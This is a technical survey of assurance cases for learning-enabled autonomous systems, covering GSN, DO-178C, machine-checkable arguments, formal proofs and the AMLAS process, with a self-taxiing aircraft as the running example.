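# Assurance cases for learning-enabled autonomous systems: formal meaning, evaluation in operation and automatic generation

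## Assurance cases and what learned components change

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Developers of reactors, railways, medical devices and aircraft write such cases to persuade people outside the project, usually a regulator, that a system is fit for a particular use.

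*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides an assurance case into five parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is the known facts that bear on the claim, such as test results, hazard logs or mathematical proofs. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, usually through layers of narrower claims. Context fixes the meaning of terms and the conditions under which the claim applies. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on without arguing for it. A widely quoted British defence definition adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon leave these adjectives out because a document that lacks those qualities can still be an assurance case.

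The developer writes the case, ideally from the start of design, when they can still change the design to close a gap in the argument. An independent assessor then looks for flaws in it, such as hazards that nobody listed and evidence that is irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support. The regulator decides whether the remaining doubt is acceptable and grants or withholds approval. The developer must then keep the case consistent with the system until the system is retired. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call it "paper safety" when the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

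### An aircraft that taxis itself

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along the runway centreline. A camera on the wing, pointed towards the nose, sends colour images of 360 by 200 pixels to a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to pictures. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. From each image it estimates the cross-track error, which is the horizontal distance between the nose wheel and the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the direction of the aircraft and the direction of the runway. A conventional controller, which works from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, turns the two estimates into steering commands. The network is the only learned component, meaning the only part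 whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. Its developers trained it before deployment, on images for which they knew the correct values of both errors.

The main claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline for the whole taxi operation, or |CTE<sub>a</sub>| < 2 m, where CTE<sub>a</sub> is the actual cross-track error, not the network's estimate. Professional pilots supplied this performance objective. Strictly, the 2 m claim is about reliability. The safety claim is that the aircraft does not run off the side of the pavement, which allows an offset of up to half the runway's width. Staying within 2 m makes running off the side much less likely, but it does not address obstacles, which need a separate claim.

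For the safety claim, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses an illustrative target of one lateral runway excursion per million taxi operations. If operations are independent, a developer would need about three million of them without an excursion to be 95% confident of meeting that target. No developer will run that many with an unapproved aircraft, so the confidence has to come from an argument that combines several kinds of evidence.

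Any such argument holds only for certain conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, light, speed and place. Asaadi and colleagues drew their data from simulated taxiing in clear and overcast weather between 7:30 a.m. and 2 p.m. Denney and Pai analyse taxiing at 25 knots at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway with no crosswind. The earlier simulations would be poor evidence for a claim about these conditions, even though the aircraft and the 2 m limit are the same.

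### From a bow-tie diagram to an argument

A bow-tie diagram shows how one hazard can arise and the barriers against it. Causes are on the left, the hazardous event is in the middle, and consequences are on the right, with the barriers on the paths between them.

In Denney and Pai's diagram for the dusk scenario, the event at the knot is the aircraft exceeding its allowed distance from the centreline. The diagram shows two of the many possible causes: a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the line, and centreline markings that the camera cannot see. The four barriers between these causes and the event are runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy, and perception failover, which disengages the learned perception function when the aircraft has strayed too far. If all four fail, emergency braking is the only barrier left before the consequence, a lateral overrun.

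Denney and Pai grade the overrun on a standard risk matrix, with a number for severity (1 is catastrophic, 5 minimal) and a letter for probability (A is frequent, E extremely improbable). The barriers change the grade from 4A to 4D, which means they make an overrun less likely but do not reduce its severity.

The diagram gives no reason to believe that the barriers work, so the argument must provide those reasons. The most common way to draw an argument is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), defined in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN has six principal elements. The table shows an illustrative fragment, with the 2 m claim above the two causes from the bow-tie.

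| Element | Drawn as | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline throughout a taxi operation | Top of the fragment |
| Context C1 | Rounded rectangle | Taxiing at 25 knots, at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway, no crosswind | G1 |
| Justification J1 | Oval marked J | The 2 m limit comes from professional pilots | G1 |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argue over each known cause of a centreline violation | G1 |
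| Assumption A1 | Oval marked A | The list of causes is complete | S1 |
| Goal G2 | Rectangle | A controller malfunction does not carry the aircraft beyond 2 m | S1 |
| Goal G3 | Rectangle | Hidden centreline markings do not carry the aircraft beyond 2 m | S1 |
| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Test report on controller failover | G2 |
| Solution Sn2 | Circle | Test report on perception failover | G3 |

Goals are claims, and solutions are references to evidence. Lines with solid arrowheads (SupportedBy) join goals, strategies and solutions. Lines with hollow arrowheads (InContextOf) attach the context, the assumption and the justification. The structure may not contain loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. The fragment as a whole means that G2 and G3, if true, are enough to establish G1, given C1 and A1.

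The reader has to judge whether it really is enough. The Safety-Critical Systems Club states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not show that it is true. An assessor would rightly question assumption A1 first. Suppose the markings are visible and the controller works, but the network mistakes a strip of sealant for the centreline. Neither G2 nor G3 covers that failure. The author could add a goal for it and put a hollow diamond underneath, the GSN symbol for a claim that nobody has yet supported. The learned component makes it hard to supply the missing argument.

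### Approval by tracing code to requirements

Airborne software normally gets its approval through DO-178C instead, a guidance document that two standards bodies, RTCA and EUROCAE, finished in 2011 and regulators recognised in 2013. The FAA's circular on its use, *AC 20-115D*, describes the guidance as a set of objectives, activities that meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been met. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft, and ranges from the most at Level A to none at Level E.

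The process depends on traceability. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes how developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. This ensures that all the code is there for a reason and that every requirement is addressed.

A process standard also rests on an argument. Holloway and Graydon wrote out the one that DO-178C leaves implicit, level by level, for the conclusion that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. They found that it depends heavily on a separate safety process and on the system requirements, and that it is difficult to discern why one step supports the next. With DO-178C, a committee settled the argument once for every product and the developer supplies the evidence, whereas whoever writes an assurance case has to make and defend an argument for the particular system. For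 conventional code, the ready-made argument saves a good deal of work, but it presupposes that somebody can write down what the software should do and then find it in the code.

### Where a learned component breaks the pattern

Nobody can write a complete specification for the taxiing network. A requirement can limit the error in the estimated distance, but it cannot define, pixel by pixel, what a centreline looks like when the paint has worn and tyre marks run across it. If engineers could specify that, they would have little need to train a network. The training images take the place of the specification, but they are only a sample of what the camera will record in operation.

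The European Union Aviation Safety Agency acknowledged some years ago, in its CoDANN II report, that for machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic" (quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026). The 2026 paper also treats the output of such systems as non-deterministic, which goes too far for a network whose parameters no longer change. Such a network will generally give the same estimate for the same image every time, but its estimate for an untested image remains uncertain.

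Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, worked through the DO-178C objectives for a trained network of this kind. Traceability fails because the network's behaviour is in its weights, numbers that a training algorithm sets automatically and that no one can practically map to particular functions. Code coverage, the measure of which statements and decisions the tests have exercised, is useful in ordinary software because an untouched branch points to a missing test or an unintended function. A network's code, however, is a sequence of arithmetic with almost no branches, so a tester can reach 100% coverage with a single random input and learn almost nothing.

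Dmitriev and colleagues did find a way to satisfy the rules at Level D, the least critical level that has any objectives. Developers would train the network as part of system design and give the software team the finished model in place of detailed low-level requirements. The objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D, so developers do not have to trace the weights to anything. This is a legitimate reading of the rules and could allow modest applications to fly, but it does not make the network any more traceable, and the full problem remains from Level C upwards. When Dmitriev and colleagues wrote, committees at EUROCAE and SAE had only recently begun work on new standards for learned components.

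Three further difficulties mainly concern time and change. One is that behaviour depends on the training data. The industrial partners of Asaadi and colleagues trained the same network design on images taken in different weather and at different times of day, which produced different networks with the same code.

The images that reach the network can also start to follow a different distribution from the ones it learned from, which is called covariate shift. A season of wet afternoons or a resurfaced runway could cause this, and earlier tests by the same team had shown that this network was vulnerable to outlying images. The evidence about the software would then be less relevant, even though the software had not changed since the regulator approved it.

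Retraining can change any or all of a network's weights together, so results for the old network do not automatically carry over to the new one. When engineers correct a fault in ordinary code, by contrast, they can trace which requirements the change affects and repeat the relevant tests.

An assurance case can accommodate all this better than a fixed list of objectives, since its author can argue from statistical tests, from monitors that run during operation, or from barriers that limit the damage when the network is wrong. But a case that is finished before deployment and never updated goes out of date for the same reasons the evidence does. Asaadi and colleagues point out that further learning or adaptation can invalidate a case that a regulator has already accepted.

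### Origins

According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, and other safety-critical industries followed. GSN came out of the ASAM-II project at the University of York in the early 1990s. Industrial users wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research. The York researchers combined the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument with methods for breaking engineering goals into smaller ones. In August 2017, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched Assured Autonomy to obtain assurance for learning-enabled systems that would continue after deployment (DARPA, 2017). The programme funded the 2020 work on the taxiing aircraft. In May 2019, DARPA announced Automated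 Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS) (DARPA, 2019). According to DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software*, the programme's premise was that the volume of evidence overwhelms human evaluators and that software should help to build and assess cases. Vanderbilt University now hosts a portal for the resulting tools.

### Formal meaning, evaluation in operation and generation

People need software to help them keep an assurance case up to date with a changing system. This software can evaluate the case while the system runs and generate all or part of it from descriptions of the design. Both tasks depend on giving the argument a formal meaning, because a program can only update or generate something whose meaning is defined.

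The 2 m claim shows why. A person reading "within 2 m of the centreline" fills in the missing detail, but a program must be given the point on the aircraft to measure from. Asaadi and colleagues measure from the nose wheel, while Denney and Pai, writing about the same kind of taxiing system four years later, measure from the long axis of the aircraft's body. Few human readers would notice the difference, but when the aircraft is at an angle to the runway, the two definitions can give different distances, so a program checking the 2 m limit could pass the aircraft on one and fail it on the other.

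Asaadi and colleagues conclude that, for evaluation in operation, any update meant for a machine must be in a computable form, either a formal language or a number. They calculate the probability that the 2 m claim holds, and would change the written argument only at fixed points between missions, when people can read the changes. Denney and Pai instead attach measured quantities with thresholds to the claims and barriers, and use them to track risk over many operations.

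*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) comes closer to rewriting a case while the system runs. Its method, ENTRUST, starts from an assurance pattern, a reusable argument with blanks in it. Developers fill some of the blanks at design time. In the paper's example, an unmanned underwater vehicle, the control software selects a new configuration during operation, produces evidence that the configuration meets three requirements, and fills in the remaining blanks. The software can complete the argument automatically because people fixed the reasoning, and what may go in each blank, in advance. Generating a case from a design model also depends on such rules. They must specify that one blank takes a hazard and another takes the barrier against it, or the program will produce a tidy diagram that nobody can check.

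Work that combines these jobs over a system's whole life is at an early stage. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework with design-time, runtime and evolution-time phases, but implements only the design-time phase. The evolution-time phase is for changes to the system itself.

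## Writing an argument that a machine can check

A program may be able to check only the shape of an assurance case's diagram, or it may also check the claims and the reasoning that joins them. Each increase in formality takes more work and lets a tool find another class of mistake. The table lists four levels in order of effort, each adding to the one above it.

| Level | What the author makes formal | Mistakes a program can find | Mistakes it misses |
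|---|---|---|---|
| Checked graph | The types of the boxes and arrows | Loops, misplaced links, claims without support | Irrelevant evidence, false claims |
| Linked case | Tests on the engineering files behind the evidence | Evidence that no longer meets its criterion | A faulty test, sub-claims too weak for the claim above them |
| Translated claims | The content of each claim | Contradictions, missing properties, conclusions without a derivation | Terms that do not fit the real system, rules that nobody wrote |
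| Proof-based case | A mathematical model of the system and its surroundings | Guarantees that the model does not meet | Anything important that the model leaves out |

Real cases mix the levels. One claim may rest on a machine-checked proof and the next on a scanned test report.

### Checking the graph

GSN's ban on loops is a well-formedness rule, which limits how the parts of a diagram may fit together. Other such rules let a solution support a goal but not the reverse. A tool can apply these rules only if it stores the diagram as data rather than as a picture. The Object Management Group, a standards consortium, publishes a data format for this, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes what SACM adds to GSN. Each claim has a status, such as assumed, axiomatic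 (needing no further support) or defeated. People writing a case can also argue for or against the link between two claims, as well as the claims themselves.

The GSN fragment in the previous section shows how little these rules cover. Suppose the author swaps the two test reports, so that the report on perception failover supports the goal about controller malfunctions. The graph still passes, because every box and arrow has the right type. The check is still worth running, because an argument for one subsystem can have more than 200 elements and a reader can easily overlook an unfinished branch.

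### Linking the case to engineering files

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) attaches small programs to the evidence. For each item, the ACME tool stores the file's type and location and a test that returns true or false. When an engineer evaluates the case, ACME finds the file for every solution, context and assumption, runs the test and marks the items that fail.

Wei and colleagues' main example is an underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond, where it could hit an obstacle or splash people working nearby. A software safety controller, the Last Response Engine, sits between the operator and the autopilot and can slow the vehicle or steer it away. They develop in detail the claim that, when this controller senses a close static obstacle, it advises the autopilot to switch to high-caution mode and reduces the speed to 0.1 m/s.

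Some of the evidence is a spreadsheet of failure rates for the parts in a sensor's power supply. The test calculates the single-point fault metric, which is the share of the safety-related failure rate that safety mechanisms cover or that does not threaten the safety goal:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ<sub>SPF</sub> + λ<sub>RF</sub>) / Σλ

Here λ is the failure rate of a safety-related part, λ<sub>SPF</sub> is the rate of dangerous faults that have no safety mechanism, and λ<sub>RF</sub> is the rate of faults that a safety mechanism misses. In the rows that Wei and colleagues print, the last two rates add up to 8.5 failures per billion hours, out of a total of 129. The metric is therefore about 0.934, above the required 0.9. If error correction caught 90% of the microcontroller's memory faults instead of 99%, the metric would fall to about 0.864, and ACME would flag the evidence at the next evaluation.

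Another test reads a model of the safety controller written in RoboChart, a graphical language for robot software whose diagrams have a mathematical meaning. It finds the transitions into high-caution mode and compares their conditions with the required ones. The evidence also includes a proof that the controller cannot deadlock, or reach a state from which no step is possible. ACME sends this proof to Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows the rules of Isabelle's logic. When the proof fails, an error marker appears on the solution that cites it.

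The tests themselves can be wrong. Wei and colleagues describe a test that examines transitions t4, t5 and t6, but in their printed code the variables t5 and t6 fetch the transitions named t6 and t7. This may be only a mistake in the printed listing, but ACME could not detect it because it has no separate record of what the test is meant to do. ACME also cannot check whether the sub-claims about mode, speed and deadlock are enough to establish the claim about obstacles. Wei and colleagues leave open the claim that the finished software behaves like the model.

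ACME can run the same kind of test on live data. In a simulation, it checked every 50 milliseconds that the obstacle readings were within set ranges. This would catch a sensor that returns impossible values but not one that returns a wrong but plausible distance.

Wei and colleagues also timed three engineers as each built one case for a power supply unit and another for a robot's navigation unit. Each engineer had a different level of tool support.

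| Tool support | Power supply (minutes) | Navigation unit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Text documents only | 505 | 1,143 |
| General modelling tools | 262 | 502 |
| ACME | 87 | 105 |

The engineer with text documents could not do the two steps that make a case run on live data. Excluding those steps, the power supply times are 505, 185 and 83 minutes. The differences are large, but with one engineer per condition nobody can separate the effect of the tool from that of the person. The study also measured only time, not whether the faster cases were better. As for size, ACME evaluated the largest real set of models, 5,689 elements, in 4.1 seconds. It took 48.3 seconds on a set padded with copies to 5,689,000 elements and ran out of memory on one a hundred times larger.

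### Translating the claims into logic

Detailed requirements for control software are the easiest claims to translate. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) provides sentence templates for engineers to fill in. A generator turns each completed sentence into a formal assertion. Depending on the assertion, FDR (for sequences of events), PRISM (for probabilities) or Isabelle checks it against a RoboChart model, and the results go back into the case as evidence. If the design changes but the requirements do not, the whole update can run automatically. The templates give the lowest-level claims an exact meaning, but they do not cover a claim such as "the software is fit for purpose".

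Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, translate a case from top to bottom. They start from Assurance 2.0, a framework by two of the paper's co-authors, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In it, a side claim justifies each step from sub-claims to a claim, defeaters record doubts, and a theory is a reusable piece of argument that case writers can apply to a particular system. The paper's example is ArduCopter, an open-source drone on surveillance missions, and the top claim is that its software is fit for purpose in its intended environment. The method has four steps.

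1. **Extract the parts of each statement.** The author records an object, a property and an environment. For the top claim, these are `arducopter_software`, `fit_for_purpose` and `arducopterEnv`. A language model can propose the entries, though Murugesan and colleagues call this support limited.
2. **Translate the case into rules.** A plug-in for the editing tool, ASCE, exports the case to s(CASP), a logic-programming system that starts from a question and works back to the facts needed to answer it. Evidence becomes facts, argument steps become rules, and the top claim becomes a query. Defeaters become constraints that count against the claims.
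3. **Query the top claim.** If s(CASP) can derive the claim, it prints a tree of the reasons. If it cannot, the analyst queries the negation and gets a tree that shows why the derivation failed. This works because s(CASP) can treat a statement as false when it finds no proof of it, which is called default negation. The convention suits a safety case, in which missing evidence should count against the claim.
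4. **Search for violated constraints.** Specialists write further rules about what a sound case must contain or must not contain, and s(CASP) looks for objects that break them.

In the last step, consistency rules forbid contradictory properties for the same object, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks". Adequacy rules list properties that must occur together. For ArduCopter, one such rule requires the software to meet its intent, to be correct and to be innocuous, meaning that anything in it beyond the intended function does no unacceptable harm. Completeness rules require every object of one type to have a given property. Other rules check that a theory comes with all the evidence it requires and that two theories do not clash, as they might if one assumed testing to Level C of DO-178C and the other assumed code coverage to Level A.

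When Murugesan and colleagues ran a completeness rule on the ArduCopter case, s(CASP) reported that the case did not record the security assessment as finished. They also give an illustrative output for a missing claim of innocuity. They mention positive feedback from people who write and assess avionics and nuclear cases, but they do not count the mistakes the method found, the mistakes it missed or its false alarms.

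Under the exported rule for the top claim, s(CASP) must prove the sub-claim that the software has the three properties, the side claim for that step, and the statement that the software is fit for purpose. This last statement repeats the content of the top claim, and the plug-in enters it as a fact by default. A successful query therefore shows that the listed support is present and that no recorded defeater stands against it. It does not test whether the three properties make software fit for purpose, because the author decided that when drawing the link.

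### The 2 m claim as a deduction

For a program to test the reasoning, each premise has to state what it contributes. Take one taxi operation and three statements about it. D means that the aircraft is inside its operational design domain throughout. E means that the network's two estimates stay within the errors the controller can tolerate. S means that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline. The argument has three premises:

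- Network: if D, then E.
- Controller: if E, then S.
- Domain: D.

The conclusion is S. As a small logic program, with one line for each premise, the argument is:

```
estimates_good :- in_domain.
within_2m :- estimates_good.
in_domain.
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The query `within_2m` succeeds. If the author deletes the third line, the same query fails, and the query `not within_2m` succeeds. The author can find the missing premise by tracing the failure back through the program. There is no proof of `within_2m` because `estimates_good` has no proof, and `estimates_good` has no proof because `in_domain` has none.

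A checker for ordinary logic finds the gap by searching for a counterexample, a situation in which the remaining premises are true and the conclusion is false. The only counterexample here is the case where D, E and S are all false. The aircraft has taxied into fog, the estimates are poor, and the aircraft has left the line. Both remaining premises are true in this case because each is an if-then statement whose condition is false.

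A cruder argument would hide the gap. Suppose the author had asserted in a single rule that the aircraft stays within 2 m if the network and the controller have passed their tests. The query would then succeed without any mention of the domain. A separate adequacy rule could catch this omission, but only if somebody thought to write it.

The checker guarantees only that if the three premises are true, the conclusion is true. It gives no reason to believe the premises. The network premise covers every image the camera could record inside the domain, including images of the strip of sealant that looks like a centreline, and no finite set of test images can prove it. The guarantee also depends on each term keeping one meaning. If the author uses `within_2m` for both the nose-wheel distance and the body-axis distance, the checker will accept the argument, although the conclusion could be false.

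### Proof assistants and contracts

Isabelle/SACM, built by Foster and colleagues, puts the whole assurance case inside the proof assistant Isabelle. The claims can still be English sentences, with links to definitions and theorems. Isabelle rejects a link if the theorem does not exist or is the wrong kind of object, and it checks again after every edit. But the claims and the links between them are parts of the document and lie outside Isabelle's logic, so Isabelle does not prove that an English claim follows from the theorem beneath it. Foster and colleagues argue that nobody can fully formalise an assurance case, because people must judge informally whether a model fits the thing it describes.

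Producing the formal evidence can still expose gaps in a specification. Foster and colleagues tried their system on Tokeneer, which guards the door of a secure area by checking each visitor's card and fingerprint. Its developers had specified it mathematically years earlier, and it had passed an independent security assessment. The Isabelle model has 60 state variables, 38 operations and 30 invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. Foster and colleagues used it to prove three security properties for which the original documents gave only semi-formal arguments. To do so, they had to add a few invariants missing from the original specification.

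*Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots* (Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi, 2019) defines the central part of a case as a mathematical object with three components, (M, As, Gr). M is a model of the machine, which repeatedly reads its sensors, takes a step and sets its outputs. The set As contains assumptions about the surroundings, and the set Gr contains guarantees. The case is valid if M is well formed and satisfies every guarantee under the assumptions.

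Many safety guarantees have the form "if p holds now, q holds from now on". A proof of such a guarantee needs a condition I, an invariant, with three properties:

1. As ∧ Inv ∧ p ⇒ I
2. I ⇒ [T] I
3. As ∧ Inv ∧ I ⇒ q

Inv is the machine's built-in invariant, T is one step of the machine, and [T] I means that I holds after every possible outcome of that step. In words, I is true at the start, every step keeps it true, and it implies q.

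Gleirscher and colleagues apply this to a mobile ground robot in three rounds. The first model has a single variable, *harm*, which starts as false, and a movement step that changes nothing. The proof that the robot causes no harm is correct but trivial, and they say the argument is nowhere near compelling. The second model adds locations, some occupied by other objects, and defines harm as the robot being in an occupied location. The robot moves only to free locations, on the assumption that nothing else enters the target location during the move. The third model adds routes and emergency braking. It guarantees that the robot does not actively hit anything beyond its minimum braking distance, provided that nothing appears on the planned route within that distance. The formal statement makes it easy to see that the guarantee does not cover a person who steps out just in front of the robot.

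A theorem allows the safety guarantees from one round's case to carry over to the next without new proofs. It applies when every step of the detailed machine matches a step that the simpler machine allowed, the new assumptions are no stronger than the old ones, and any new guarantees have been proved. Guarantees of progress do not carry over automatically, because the detailed model may remove movements that the simpler one allowed, including those that took the robot to its goal.

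For the taxiing aircraft, the theorem would help an engineer who adds detail to a model of the steering controller. It would help much less with a retrained network, because it requires every output of the new network to match one the old model allowed, and better test scores do not show that.

A pair made up of an assumption and a guarantee is a contract, and contracts can be joined in a network in which the guarantee of one component meets the assumption of another. The underwater vehicle's case has this structure on a small scale: the claim about obstacles depends on public claims in separate modules for the sensors and the autopilot. For the aircraft, an illustrative set of contracts might be:

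| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Domain monitor | Its own sensors work | The aircraft stops before conditions leave the domain |
| Network | Conditions are inside the domain and the centreline is in view | The estimates stay within the controller's limits |
| Controller | The estimates stay within those limits | The aircraft stays within 2 m |

A checker looks for assumptions that no other component or stated condition of the surroundings guarantees. In the table, nothing guarantees that the centreline is in view. The controller could do so by keeping the aircraft near the line, where the camera can see it, but this requires good estimates from the network, which in turn depend on the line being in view. GSN forbids such a loop.

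The invariant method addresses this problem by arguing from one time step to the next. The engineer assumes that the aircraft starts within 2 m of the line, and must then prove that if it is within 2 m at one step, the line is in view, the estimates are good, and the aircraft is still within 2 m at the next step. The invariant would also have to limit the heading, because an aircraft that is 1.9 m out and pointing away from the line will soon be more than 2 m out. Formal proof is useful here because it forces the engineer to find that extra condition.

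### Whether the steps should be deductive

True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive step but only make the conclusion of an inductive step likely. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, treats the step from evidence to a claim as inductive but wants the reasoning that joins claims to be deductive. In Assurance 2.0, arguments should be mainly deductive, an approach its developers call natural language deductivism. The argument can stay in ordinary English, but its author has to state every premise the conclusion needs.

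The 2 m argument shows the appeal of this. If its author leaves out the domain premise and calls the step inductive, an assessor may sense that something is missing but has no specific claim to dispute. Once the author writes the premise down, the assessor can direct the doubt at that premise and ask who checks the weather, how often, and what happens if fog arrives halfway along the runway. How much doubt is acceptable is a separate question about degrees of belief.

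In *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution In Search of a Problem?*, Graydon accepts that engineers can sometimes prove that code implements a formal specification. He argues that this does not show that formal notation improves an assurance argument, or that any improvement is worth its cost. Formalisation could even do harm by limiting the audience to people who can read logic. For example, the pilots who supplied the 2 m limit might be unable to review an argument that depends on their advice. Graydon surveys the literature and asks for evidence of the benefits.

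The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Rushby and Bloomfield's demand is about the strength of each step, and an author can meet it by adding one English sentence. Graydon's objection about readers is about symbols, so it has more force against a case written wholly in logic than against a deductive argument in plain words.

Murugesan and colleagues agree with Graydon that complete formal notations are hard to write and review. They therefore keep the English text beside a "minimally" formal version, and s(CASP) produces justifications that people can read. This answers only part of the objection, because a reviewer who reads only the English cannot tell whether the recorded object, property and environment match it. If they do not, the program has checked a different argument, so somebody still has to read both versions.

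Philosophers have a similar debate about everyday arguments. In *What is Wrong with Deductivism?*, Bermejo-Luque distinguishes the view that we should interpret all arguments as deductive from the view that only deductive inferences are good, and she rejects the second. In *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction*, Shecaira (2018) defends a narrower claim, that it is useful to offer deductively valid arguments with plausible premises. Assurance 2.0 is easiest to defend in this narrower form, as advice to writers.

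Deductivism is too strict a test of whether an inference is good. Three million independent taxi operations without an excursion are strong evidence of a low excursion rate, although they do not entail it. An author can make the inference to next year's operations deductive by adding the premise that they will resemble the tested ones, but the uncertainty then lies in that premise. Adding it is an improvement only if the assessor then examines it.

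Greenwell and colleagues examined three industrial safety cases and found logical fallacies in all of them, and the two reviewers of each case differed considerably in the flaws they found. This is good evidence of a problem, but the evidence that formal arguments solve it is much weaker. The missing invariants in Tokeneer show the value of proving properties of a system model. Graydon does not dispute that value, but he questions whether it helps to formalise the assurance argument that rests on such proofs.

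In a fair test, researchers would plant known mistakes in several cases, give some reviewers the plain version and others the formal one, and compare the mistakes each group found and the hours it spent. Murugesan and colleagues report no such trial, and the timing comparison by Wei and colleagues did not count mistakes. On present evidence, it seems sensible to write out every premise in plain language, which takes little effort, and to use logical notation only for the parts of a case that a tool will recheck often.

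## Supporting the claims about a learned component

The network premise of the 2 m argument is that, inside the operational design domain, the network's estimation errors stay within what the controller can tolerate. Support for this premise has to come from how engineers specified, trained and tested the network. Equipment around the network can also limit the damage when an estimate is wrong.

The University of York's method for organising these reasons is AMLAS, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with an assurance pattern in GSN, whose blanks the developer fills with the documents from that stage. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues,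 2025) applies the process to a stop-sign detector and reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. AMLAS involves a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians and counts 34 evidence artefacts.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The last column of the table applies each stage to the taxiing aircraft, with invented details.

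| Stage | Claim | Main evidence or context | For the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's engineers gave it, in the stated environment | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Perception is good enough to keep the aircraft on the pavement |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model capture the intent of those on the component | Expert review; simulation | The distance estimate is within 0.5 m of the truth, including at dusk and on wet ground |
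| 3. Data | The data are sufficient for training and verification | Checks against data requirements; a log of how the team collected the data | Images include worn and wet markings, taken from the real camera position |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Internal test results; a log of design decisions | The team compares candidate networks on images outside the training set |
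| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on new inputs | Independent tests, formal proofs or both | A separate team tests sealant strips, tyre marks and glare |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the working system | Integration tests; a log of predicted errors; monitors and fallbacks | Taxi trials include perception failover |

Stage 1 relies on an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers have given the component the right requirements. The argument for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

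For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from how many signs a careful human driver would miss in 1,000 miles. The engineers then allow for the number of signs on the road, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance. In the example, the detector must therefore find a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 m of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

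Stage 2 turns all three requirements into one requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed signs, false alarms and the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of a sign. An assessor should question this step because two detectors can have the same score but different miss rates, and because the score averages over many settings of the detector's confidence threshold, whereas the car uses one. Paterson and colleagues accept that the developer must show that 0.90 is high enough for all three requirements, but their example omits the calculation. Three separate limits would be easier to defend, and Hawkins and colleagues had already warned against relying on a single measure.

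The detector must also maintain its score across different conditions, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data requirements include images of every viable one. AMLAS also requires data that are relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads do not have. They also add synthetic images because the collection has too few images of heavy rain.

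The developers train on one set of data and compare candidate networks on a second. A separate team verifies the network on a third set, which the developers never see. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who know which image a network got wrong can find a model that gets that image right but still has the general weakness behind the error. The verification team tries to break the network with realistic but difficult inputs, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Its results are stronger evidence than the log of design decisions, because a sensible choice of network does not show that the trained network works.

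*Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (Hu et al., 2025) argues that AMLAS does not deal adequately with changes in the surroundings, such as frost or dimmer light. The paper proposes an extension, AMLAS-r, which adds an argument that performance stays "reasonably unaffected" by such changes. It calls this property reliability, so the term here does not mean a low failure rate.

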